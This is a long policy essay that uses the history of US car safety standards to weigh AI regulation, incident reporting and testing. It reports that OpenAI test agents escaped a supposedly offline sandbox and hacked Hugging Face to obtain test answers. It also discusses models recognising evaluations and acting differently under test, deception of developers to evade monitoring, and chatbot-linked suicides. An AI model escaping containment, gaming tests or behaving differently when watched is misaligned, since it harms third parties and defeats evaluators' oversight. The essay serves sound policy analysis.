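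Critics are right that crash records don't show whether people who buckle up have more crashes, but the increase would have to be very large to overturn the conclusion that the standards saved lives. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a car occupant's risk of death in a crash by 45 percent. People who buckled up would need to have 82 percent more potentially fatal crashes to cancel that benefit. With 10 percent more, their risk of death would still be about 40 percent lower than before, although pedestrians would face the extra crashes without any protection.

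A smaller offset from riskier driving is harder to rule out. Deaths among people in cars and light trucks rose from 30,177 in 1984 to 34,245 in 1988, just as millions of them began to wear belts. Kahane's model reconciles these facts by estimating that the number of deaths that would have happened without any safety technology grew by 30 percent in those four years. Americans were driving more, which explains part of the growth. The most reckless drivers may also have been the last to buckle up, so that the new belt wearers were people who seldom had bad crashes. But riskier driving would produce the same pattern, and fatal-crash records alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

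The safety devices protect people in crashes. Drivers probably offset some of that benefit by driving less carefully, but nowhere near all of it.

### Would carmakers have fitted the devices anyway?

A law that requires only the safety devices carmakers were about to install anyway saves few lives, however good the devices are. For anyone who wants to use the 1966 law as a precedent, the number of lives saved by the law itself matters more than the total saved by the devices, but it is also the hardest part to measure.

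Simons and colleagues tried to separate the lives saved by the standards from those saved by voluntarily fitted safety equipment. They credited the standards with 552,174 lives up to 2019, or 64 percent of the total. NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, made no such distinction and attributed all 860,000 to the standards.

Even 64 percent rests on the generous assumption that, without a rule, the share of new vehicles with each device would never have grown beyond its level just before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30 percent of new cars had a device at that point and all new cars have it later, the study permanently attributes the other 70 percent to the rule.

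In the 2007 model year, about when NHTSA proposed requiring stability control, 20 percent of new cars and 49 percent of new light trucks had it. The method assumes that without the rule, manufacturers would have kept installing it at about those rates through 2019. But Mashaw and Harfst estimate that it would have reached every vehicle by 2015 at the latest, even without the rule. If so, the rule should probably not get credit for most of the lives that stability control saved after 2015.

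The study may also underestimate the effect of the standards. Some equipment that makers fitted early may have fallen short of the later standard, in which case the figures leave out the improvement that the standard required. Energy-absorbing steering columns reached production just before the first standards, so the study's method counts most of them as voluntary. But the makers may well have been responding to the GSA's list and the new Act. If so, the figures understate what the campaign of 1965 and 1966 achieved.

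The effect therefore varies with the rule. The threat of regulation probably led carmakers to add some equipment sooner, before the first standards applied. Air bags are the best case for a mandate, because carmakers had shown little interest in selling them before the government pushed for them, although nobody knows how soon they would have become common otherwise. For the later rules, a gain of a few years is more plausible than a permanent one. The 64 percent figure is probably too high an estimate of the written standards' effect, and no study in this literature gives a firm figure to replace it.

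### Other countries, and people outside the car

American roads are still not unusually safe, though one might expect them to be if American regulation had been unusually effective. In *Vital Signs*, Sauber-Schatz, Ederer and colleagues (2016) compared the United States with 19 other high-income countries. From 2000 to 2013, road deaths per person fell by 31 percent in the United States, the smallest fall in the group, and by an average of 56 percent in the other countries.

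The gap then widened. Between 2013 and 2022, the American traffic death rate rose 22.5 percent, to 12.76 per 100,000 people, while the median change in 27 other rich countries was a 19.4 percent drop, according to *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, an analysis by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Geography explains part of the difference in fatality rates between the United States and other countries. Kahane, in *Comparison of 2013 VMT fatality rates*, found that rural local roads in the United States had 6.6 times as many deaths per mile as urban interstates, so a densely settled country has an advantage. After he adjusted for such differences, American states had rates much like those of comparable countries. But geography changes slowly, so it can't explain why the trends diverged so sharply.

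These comparisons provide little evidence about whether American vehicle standards worked, because the other countries regulate cars too. They do show that safer cars are not enough to keep the death rate from rising. American vehicles kept getting safer for the people inside them after 2013, but the national death rate rose anyway.

Pedestrians did worst, with a death rate in the United States that rose by 50 percent between 2013 and 2022, while the median change elsewhere was a 24.7 percent fall. More than 7,000 American pedestrians now die each year, nearly a fifth of all traffic deaths. Of the 613,501 people Kahane estimates were saved, only 2,936 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, less than half of one percent.

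Saylor, in *The Road to Transportation Justice* (2022), argues that this neglect followed from treating safety as a service to car buyers. By the mid-1970s, NHTSA's researchers had recognised that the design of large vehicles endangered other people. The agency tried several times to write rules for pedestrian protection and for collisions between vehicles of different sizes, but abandoned every attempt. The Act's wording allowed such rules, since it required the agency to protect the public and not only the buyer.

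Saylor's best example is a 2003 Senate hearing. NHTSA's administrator, Jeffrey Runge, testified that when a pickup and a car met head-on, people in the car were 6.2 times as likely to die as people in the pickup, and 26 times as likely when the pickup struck the side of the car. The hearing also dealt with rollovers, which mostly endanger the vehicle's own occupants. Each problem killed roughly 2,000 people a year. Congress ordered a rule on rollovers, which led to compulsory stability control, but NHTSA relied on a voluntary agreement among automakers to reduce the danger to people in other cars. In 2016 pickups were still 158 percent more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit.

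Saylor also blames the growth of SUVs and pickups for much of the rise in pedestrian deaths, because a tall, blunt front does more damage to a person on foot. This is plausible but unlikely to be the whole explanation, since SUVs have also become popular in countries where pedestrian deaths fell. He argues more convincingly that buyers have good reason to pay for devices that protect their own families, and much less reason to pay for ones that protect strangers. The market was therefore least likely to protect people outside the car, so a mandate could have added the most protection there.

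### Were the standards worth the money?

The average new car in 2019 had $2,428 worth of safety equipment connected with the federal standards, not counting equipment that every 1965 car already had. This equipment added 239 pounds to the car, which increased its fuel use. Simons and colleagues estimate that such equipment cost a total of $1.05 trillion from 1968 to 2019, in 2019 dollars and including the extra fuel.

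The study values the benefits in two ways. The broader method puts a price on lost life and health, and gives $17.3 trillion. The narrower method counts only losses such as medical bills, lost work, property damage and traffic delays, and gives $3.7 trillion. Even on the narrower count, benefits were about three and a half times costs. The ratio was slightly higher for the part that the study attributes to the standards, with benefits of $2.27 trillion and costs of $586 billion.

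These margins leave a lot of room for error. On the narrower count, the equipment would still have paid for itself if worse driving had cancelled half of the safety benefit. The study leaves out the cost of campaigns to make people wear belts, but including it probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Uncertainty about which equipment manufacturers would have fitted without the standards matters less here than it did for the number of lives saved, because that equipment is excluded from both the costs and the benefits.

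The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the programme as a whole was worth its cost, but it doesn't show that every standard was. The study combines the effects of decades of rules, so the large gains from belts and steering columns can make the total high even if other rules achieved nothing measurable.

The case for the standards also looked weaker early on, because buyers pay for a device when they buy the car, but the lives it saves are spread over the years the car stays on the road. By the study's figures, the equipment cost about $2 million per life saved in 1975 and about half that in 2019, not counting the injuries it prevented. When Peltzman published his criticism, Americans had been paying for the standards for seven years and had received only a small part of the benefit.

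## Are AI harms too hidden and scattered to drive a similar campaign?

People often doubt that the automobile campaign is any guide to AI because many AI harms don't leave the kind of evidence that road deaths did. In 1965 carmakers and their critics quoted the same count of road deaths, and each death had left a wreck, a police report and a name. By contrast, if a computer program wrongly gives a patient low priority for extra care, she and her doctor may never find out.

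The objection treats four requirements as one, though a harm can meet some and not others. First, somebody has to notice the harm. Second, it has to happen in a particular place to an identifiable victim, or newspapers and legislators have little to work with. Third, investigators have to trace it to a design choice by the maker, or nobody knows which design to change. Fourth, somebody has to count the cases, or nobody can tell whether the problem is growing or, later, whether a rule has worked. The ratings below are rough judgements.

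| Case | Noticed? | Place and victim? | Traceable to a design choice? | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash in 1965 | At once | Yes | Only by comparing many crashes | Deaths well, injuries badly |
| Death after long chatbot conversations | The death, yes; the chatbot's part, only if someone reads the messages | Yes | Partly | No official count |
| Biased decision tool | Rarely | Usually a group, seldom a named person | Yes, once an auditor has the data | Only where someone audits |
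| AI-assisted cyberattack | Usually, sometimes late | The victim, yes; the attacker, often not | Only with the developer's or attacker's records | Attacks in part, AI's share hardly at all |
| Possible future catastrophe | Not yet, though smaller warnings have occurred | Potentially everyone | Perhaps, but too late | Near misses at most |

### Suicides, a hack and a catastrophe that has not happened

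A death after long chatbot conversations leaves a grieving family and often a complete record of what the product did. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes widely reported suicides of people, many of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Families' lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. In one respect, a chat record is better evidence than a wrecked car, because nobody has to reconstruct what the machine did. But even a full transcript can't show whether the person would have died without the chatbot.

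A regulator needs to decide only whether a different chatbot design would make suicides less likely, which requires comparing many users. That is easier than deciding whether a chatbot caused one person's despair. Likewise, a collapsible steering column was worth having no matter who caused the crash.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) doubt that investigators should look for one faulty component. Drawing on disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion, they argue that accidents come from the way software, people and company incentives interact, and can happen when every component works to specification. They read Nader as making a similar point about cars. Their argument is a good warning against blaming the AI model for everything. But many of the first federal standards dealt with single parts of the car, and some of those parts saved tens of thousands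 of people in crashes that had many causes.

The best-documented cyberattack by AI had no human attacker. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

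The victim therefore noticed quickly, but tracing the attack to a design choice required records that only OpenAI had. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI let outside investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had detected something irregular weeks earlier, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. A rule-maker would most want to know about those safeguards.

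The evidence is even worse for attacks that people carry out with AI, because attackers do not disclose their tools and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha's team concluded that the public data were insufficient to determine whether harm from such attacks was rising relative to exposure.

Learning about AI catastrophes the way carmakers learned about crashes would mean waiting for several to happen and comparing them, which is unacceptable if an AI system could help to kill thousands of people. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that policymakers should therefore also use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Such evidence is easier to dispute than the deaths of 49,000 motorists, because sceptics can call it speculative.

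Near misses are harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts had expected only a "Three Mile Island for AI" to move policymakers. The 1979 accident at that nuclear plant released little radiation but transformed the politics of nuclear power. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody and seems to have cost little. Even so, by November California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the hack, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Two days after that report, the state announced proposals for mandatory standards.

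AI harms are visible enough to attract political attention. A few of them have victims whom voters can picture, and a few such harms were enough in 1966. Tracing and counting harms matter more when a legislature writes a standard and later checks whether it worked. AI is much further behind on both tasks.

### A bias that only statistics could find

Some victims of automated decisions know immediately that something is wrong. Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for cheating on unemployment benefits. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. Russell could see that his own case was a mistake, but not that the system had falsely flagged thousands of others.

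In other cases there is no visible mistake. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a nurse who keeps in touch and arranges appointments. One widely used tool gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores. The tool did not take race into account.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records at a large teaching hospital to see whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8.

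The tool predicted what a patient would cost, because its developer had used cost as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

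No patient could have discovered this bias, and no doctor could have seen it in one patient's score. But once the researchers had the data, they traced it to a single design choice more clearly than anyone ever traced a death to the Corvair's suspension. They also worked with the developer to test a remedy, a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. In national data on 3.7 million patients, the new score reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

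The study did not measure how many people became sicker or died because they missed the extra help. A campaigner would want that number and a patient willing to testify, but such a patient is hard to find among people who don't know that a nurse should have called them.

### Crashes were visible, but their causes were not

The harm from cars was hidden in much the same way. A witness to a crash in 1950 might see a drunk driver and a passenger lying dead on the road, but could not see that a stronger door latch would have kept the passenger alive. The Cornell finding about ejection came from statistics, as did Obermeyer's finding about cost.

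The objection therefore overstates how obvious the case against cars was. The deaths were easy to see, but people blamed drivers for them, and the design causes stayed hidden for decades after cars became common.

An important difference remains, which is that the evidence about AI systems is mostly on private computers. Car wrecks lay on public roads, so a sergeant in Indiana could start recording what victims had struck without asking General Motors. Obermeyer's team needed a hospital's records, and anyone who wants to compare thousands of chatbot conversations needs the developer's cooperation or a legal order. Researchers with access could work faster than Cornell did, because AI records are often more detailed than a police form, but those without it may not be able to start.

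### How many people it takes to detect a harm

Nobody dies in a car crash without a car, so the number of crash deaths was itself a measure of harm. But people also kill themselves without having talked to a chatbot, and doctors overlooked patients before there was any software to help. To show that an AI system adds to such harm, researchers have to find a difference between people who use it and similar people who don't. Standard statistics gives the number of people they need in each group:

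n ≈ 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of people harmed in the two groups. The formula works for rare harms and comes from comparing a real difference with the play of chance:

1. In groups of n people, the expected difference in the number of cases is n × (p2 − p1).
2. Chance alone typically moves that difference by about the square root of n × (p1 + p2).
3. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For that, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times the typical chance movement.
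4. They also want 80 percent power, meaning that they would detect a real effect four times out of five. That requires a further margin of 0.84.
5. The expected difference must therefore be 2.8 times the chance movement. The square of 2.8 is 7.84, and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a harm strikes 1 person in 10,000 each year, a little below the rate at which Americans die on the roads.

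| Change in risk | People needed per group | Expected cases in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| Rises by 10 percent, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 | About 16.5 million | 1,646 and 1,811 |
| Rises by 10 percent, but from 1 to 1.1 in 100 | About 165,000 | 1,646 and 1,811 |

A product could raise a rare risk of death by a tenth and kill many people across a country without any ordinary study detecting it. If 100 million people used the product, an increase in annual risk from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 extra deaths a year.

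The largest chatbots have enough users for a study of death rates. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. But somebody would have to learn which users later died and find a similar comparison group. Lonely or desperate people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a higher death rate among users could reflect who they were to begin with, however large the sample. A developer could avoid this problem by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users, but it would still need to find out what happened to both halves.

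Ford's 1955 belt study needed just 162 cars because it covered only cars that had crashed, where injuries were common. AI researchers could likewise study only the conversations in which danger arises. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Using the company's figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations that were undesirable fell from around 20 percent in August and September 2025 to 8 percent from October. By the formula above, about 150 conversations per version would be enough to detect that improvement.

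However, a bad reply is only a possible cause of death, like a car door that comes open in a crash. The Cornell team could count open doors fairly easily, but it also had to show that people thrown through them suffered worse injuries. For chatbots, researchers would have to measure how much a bad reply adds to the risk of suicide, which would again require a large number of cases.

### Crash records and AI incident databases

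The federal fatal-crash database, which Kahane used to estimate lives saved, is an example of thorough counting. It includes every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days. Analysts in each state combine the police report with other official records, such as death certificates and vehicle registrations. The database includes each vehicle's make and model, so researchers can compare designs.

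Even this system leaves out crashes in which nobody died, and NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about nearly a third of crashes that cause injury. It also didn't exist in 1965, when campaigners had little more than an agreed total of deaths and Cornell's sample of wrecks. Congress still passed a safety law in 1966, so good statistics were not a precondition for one.

The best-known AI equivalents mostly collect news reports. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of all submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that sorts news articles automatically. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. It may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one case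 can appear several times.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into such a database as a funnel. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, and a record must survive. Then the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of the six stages, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

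Researchers tested whether incident databases could show how often chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of which concerned individual people. The OECD monitor had 77, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. They estimated from usage data and OpenAI's figures that about 4 million conversations that year fit the description. Presumably very few of those conversations led to an injury, but the databases could not have shown how often chatbots failed in this way.

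Rising numbers are also hard to interpret. The estimated number of bad conversations grew from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the number in which people sought this kind of support grew from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 percent to about a third. Nader and the National Safety Council had the same argument about whether to measure traffic deaths per person or per mile, and here too both the total and the rate matter. The AI figures are much less certain than the traffic figures because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers have only medium confidence in the trend.

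What makes news largely determines which harms get into the databases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive their users or developers, notes that journalists favour stories that are novel, emotional or deadly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on 1,331 incidents involving children, says that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce a reportable event.

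A campaign based on these records would probably lead to rules about suicides long before rules about biased scoring. Similarly, decades of car safety standards did far more for occupants than for pedestrians, even though pedestrian deaths were also easy to identify.

Harms from automated driving are counted better than most AI harms. NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha's team ranks vehicle crash filings with the most reliable kind of evidence. AI harms can be counted when they happen in a familiar setting and a regulator uses its legal powers to require reports.

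### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that has been in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of incident:

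- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk does harm. The law sets this level at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

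None of these clearly covers the suicide of one chatbot user or a biased medical tool. The Hugging Face hack fell outside them too. In August an official from the emergency office told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had already explained why it might not. Three of the categories require actual harm, and the fourth depends on facts about deception and risk that an investigation would have to establish. The law thus requires a developer to report only once it knows the facts that the report would lead others to investigate.

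*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. So far the law has given the public very little evidence. An incident report needs little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena, and the bill exempts these reports from California's public records law (text reproduced by the law firm Sidley). The emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Anonymity may encourage companies to report honestly, but it prevents outsiders from comparing one company's systems with another's. Nader made the same complaint about the Council's crash figures.

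New York has adopted California's definition, but its law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. The term includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system led to it indirectly. On paper, this could cover both a suicide linked to a chatbot and a discriminatory tool. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report most other incidents.

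The European reporting duty applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and, under a separate article, to the most powerful general-purpose models. The duties for those models took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Mengesha and colleagues also note that no authority has to combine or publish the reports.

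A company can also report only the incidents it knows about. The developer of the health-care tool had worried about bias but had not found it, so a duty to report incidents would have produced no report until somebody compared the scores with patients' illnesses. Automatic monitoring inside companies also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38 percent of incidents.

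The proposals California announced in November would widen incident reporting and require independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Arnold and Llerena would add regular reports on models that companies use only internally. If developers also had to publish the same few measurements and the number of people exposed every year, researchers could start to compare AI systems as Cornell compared cars.

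## Can an AI system be given something like a crash test?

When engineers crash a car into a barrier, they measure what happens to the dummy. Most safety testing of AI measures how often a model makes a mistake, which is closer to a driving test. In a crash test for AI, testers would assume that the model has made a mistake and measure the damage.

### Limiting the harm after a mistake

The harm a product does is roughly the number of mistakes multiplied by the average harm from each. Suppose a coding assistant wrongly deletes a folder once in 10,000 tasks, and the user needs 40 hours to rebuild it. Over a million tasks, users lose 4,000 hours. A model that makes the mistake half as often reduces the loss to 2,000 hours. Keeping the old model but adding a backup that restores a folder in six minutes reduces it to 10 hours.

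Choi (2019), in *Crashworthy Code*, applied this idea to software-controlled machines such as delivery drones. He argued that the law should not demand complex software that never fails, because nobody can write it. The law could instead demand fault tolerance, meaning a design that keeps a failure from doing serious damage. Margot Kaminski, in her Jotwell review of the article, quotes his warning that even lavish quality checks can leave errors "so basic a jury would be appalled". Choi was writing about lawsuits, but a regulator could use the same distinction.

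At least four features of an AI system can limit harm in this way:

- Restricted permissions. An assistant with no access to a user's email account cannot send an embarrassing email from it, however badly the model errs.
- Reversible actions. The user can restore what the system changed.
- A working stop function. A person can halt the system in the middle of a task, whatever the model is producing at the time.
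- A hand-over to human help. When a conversation shows signs of a crisis, the system puts the user in touch with a person.

Better training and filters that block dangerous requests are different, because they make the mistake rarer.

Reversing an action is often hard. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, into five classes. The mildest covers actions that only read information, and the most serious includes sending content to outsiders. Under the paper's criteria, an exact restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state and the ability to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a public message does not meet this last condition, because people may already have read it.

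Restoring a file can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work. In another, removing a table that the agent had added made a database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row that someone had since entered. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but when the edits overlapped, it left the conflict to be resolved later.

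Few researchers have built such features. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back the effects of a bad record in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to roll back effects outside the system, such as a payment.

Less is known about commercial products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents for details such as emergency stops and sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, and they found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Some of the others may have good safeguards that their makers haven't described.

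Usage data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are more encouraging. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions taken by customers' agents. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible. But a Claude model made these judgements, and the company could not see everything its customers had built. Nearly half of the actions were also in software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work.

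### What physics does for a crash test

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole comparison with cars. Regulators tend to treat a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions on which researchers score AI models, as a kind of crash test. The paper points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour should also withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers can make this prediction because they know which causes matter, such as speed and the car's structure. Nobody has a comparable theory that links a model's benchmark score to its behaviour in use.

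Engineers can use the stopping-distance formula to apply a result at one speed to other speeds. At the same deceleration, halving the speed cuts the distance an occupant's chest needs to stop by three-quarters, so a car with enough room at 30 miles per hour has more than enough at 15. Evaluators have no formula for calculating the risk that a model will answer a new question dangerously from its answers to 160 earlier ones.

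The team tested how much scores change with trivial differences in how a request is written. They took 160 harmful requests, ten from each of 16 categories in AIR-Bench, a collection based on regulations and company policies. They made 20 versions of each request, which asked for the same thing but differed in details such as capital letters or the polite phrase at the start. Eleven open models, which anyone can download and run, gave 35,200 responses, and another model judged whether each was a proper refusal.

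For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percent between the versions. Mixtral 8x7B's score varied by as much as 20 percent, a difference of about 32 refusals on 160 requests. A regulator could therefore approve or reject the same model depending on how the laboratory had typed the questions.

The spread between the best and worst of 20 versions makes the problem look bigger than it usually is. When the researchers compared the versions in pairs, a median of 24 percent of the pairs differed by a statistically significant amount. The models were small, and Mixtral dates from 2023. The experiment is good evidence that a refusal score can depend on trivial details, but it doesn't show how much today's leading models vary.

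Chance is a further problem, even with fixed wording. The example performance standard in the first section requires a system to refuse at least 99 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. Suppose each refusal is independent of the others.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing with 99 of 100 | Chance of passing with 9,900 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 19 percent | Practically zero |
| 99.5 percent | 91 percent | Practically 100 percent |

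With only 100 requests, a developer whose system should fail could repeat the test five times and would probably pass once. A good system would fail about one time in eleven. The Sixth Circuit rejected the government's crash-dummy specification for much the same defect after Chrysler challenged it. Using more requests would fix the errors that come from chance. To fix those that come from wording, the government's laboratory could choose the wordings itself and count only the worst score. Neither measure helps with requests unlike any in the test, which is the harder part of Stanovsky's objection.

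### Newer models are steadier but still slip

Later studies give mixed evidence on whether wording changes a model's answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight current models answered an 18-item questionnaire ten times in its published wording and ten times in a paraphrase. The average scores for the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. But the questionnaire was about beliefs, and nobody was trying to get a dangerous answer. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers.

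*Measured or Real?* (2026) found more variation among small open models. Each model answered 2,365 easy science questions under 32 set-ups, and one very small model's accuracy varied by 26 points. Most of that variation came from the number of worked examples in the prompt, and less from the wording. A larger model in the same series varied by only 4 points. Capable models probably vary less on average, but a test would have to standardize much more than the text of the questions.

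Average accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure for safety. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

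Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will be right four times in a row about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The four-in-a-row figure is still more useful, because a user who relies on a system all day depends on a long run of correct answers. The 1966 Act similarly required the maker to certify every car it sold rather than the average car.

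The exam's failure rates don't apply to everyday use. Kelly's team based a family of questions on an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd. And 73 percent of the wrong answers involved vision, where giving the model more time to reason helped far less than it did with text. The exam shows that a model can be able to do a simple task and still fail at it now and then, though it doesn't measure safety. A regulator that tested each question once would often miss such failures.

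### When a model can recognise the test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can often distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each was. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models scored higher than its predecessors.

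A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. One outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

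Li's team measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when its output mentions that it is being tested. The same paper cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved under test as it did with real users. Testers can therefore sometimes find out how a model behaves in real use, but only if they have access to its internals.

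Cars have also behaved differently under test, though in their case by design. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to compare samples of real use with the test results, which again requires the developer's records.

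### Crash tests had gaps of their own

Stanovsky describes the crash test a little too favorably. The frontal barrier test provides almost no information about side crashes or pedestrian impacts. Lower speed does not always mean less harm, either. An early air bag fired with much the same force in a mild crash as in a severe one, so it could kill a child in a collision that everyone would otherwise have survived. NHTSA ran all its Corvair tests at full load, so they did not cover a nearly empty car.

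Even so, these failures support part of his team's argument. Jerry Titus could fix the Corvair with sandbags because he knew that weight mattered, and engineers could add child dummies once they knew that size and distance mattered. They had a short list of causes to vary. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and few people would have guessed that it should include capital letters.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, think that AI testing can mature as car testing did. They ask for measurements that track real-world risks, repeated revision of those measurements, and public institutions with the money to do the work. One of their examples is crashworthiness, which European rules later widened to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Another is the thermometer. Early thermometers disagreed with each other, and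 people learned more about temperature by working out why.

They propose a feedback loop between laboratory tests and real-world use. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model writes working code, but monitoring after release shows that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The testers should then add a test of whether users can understand the code. As of December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with the system.

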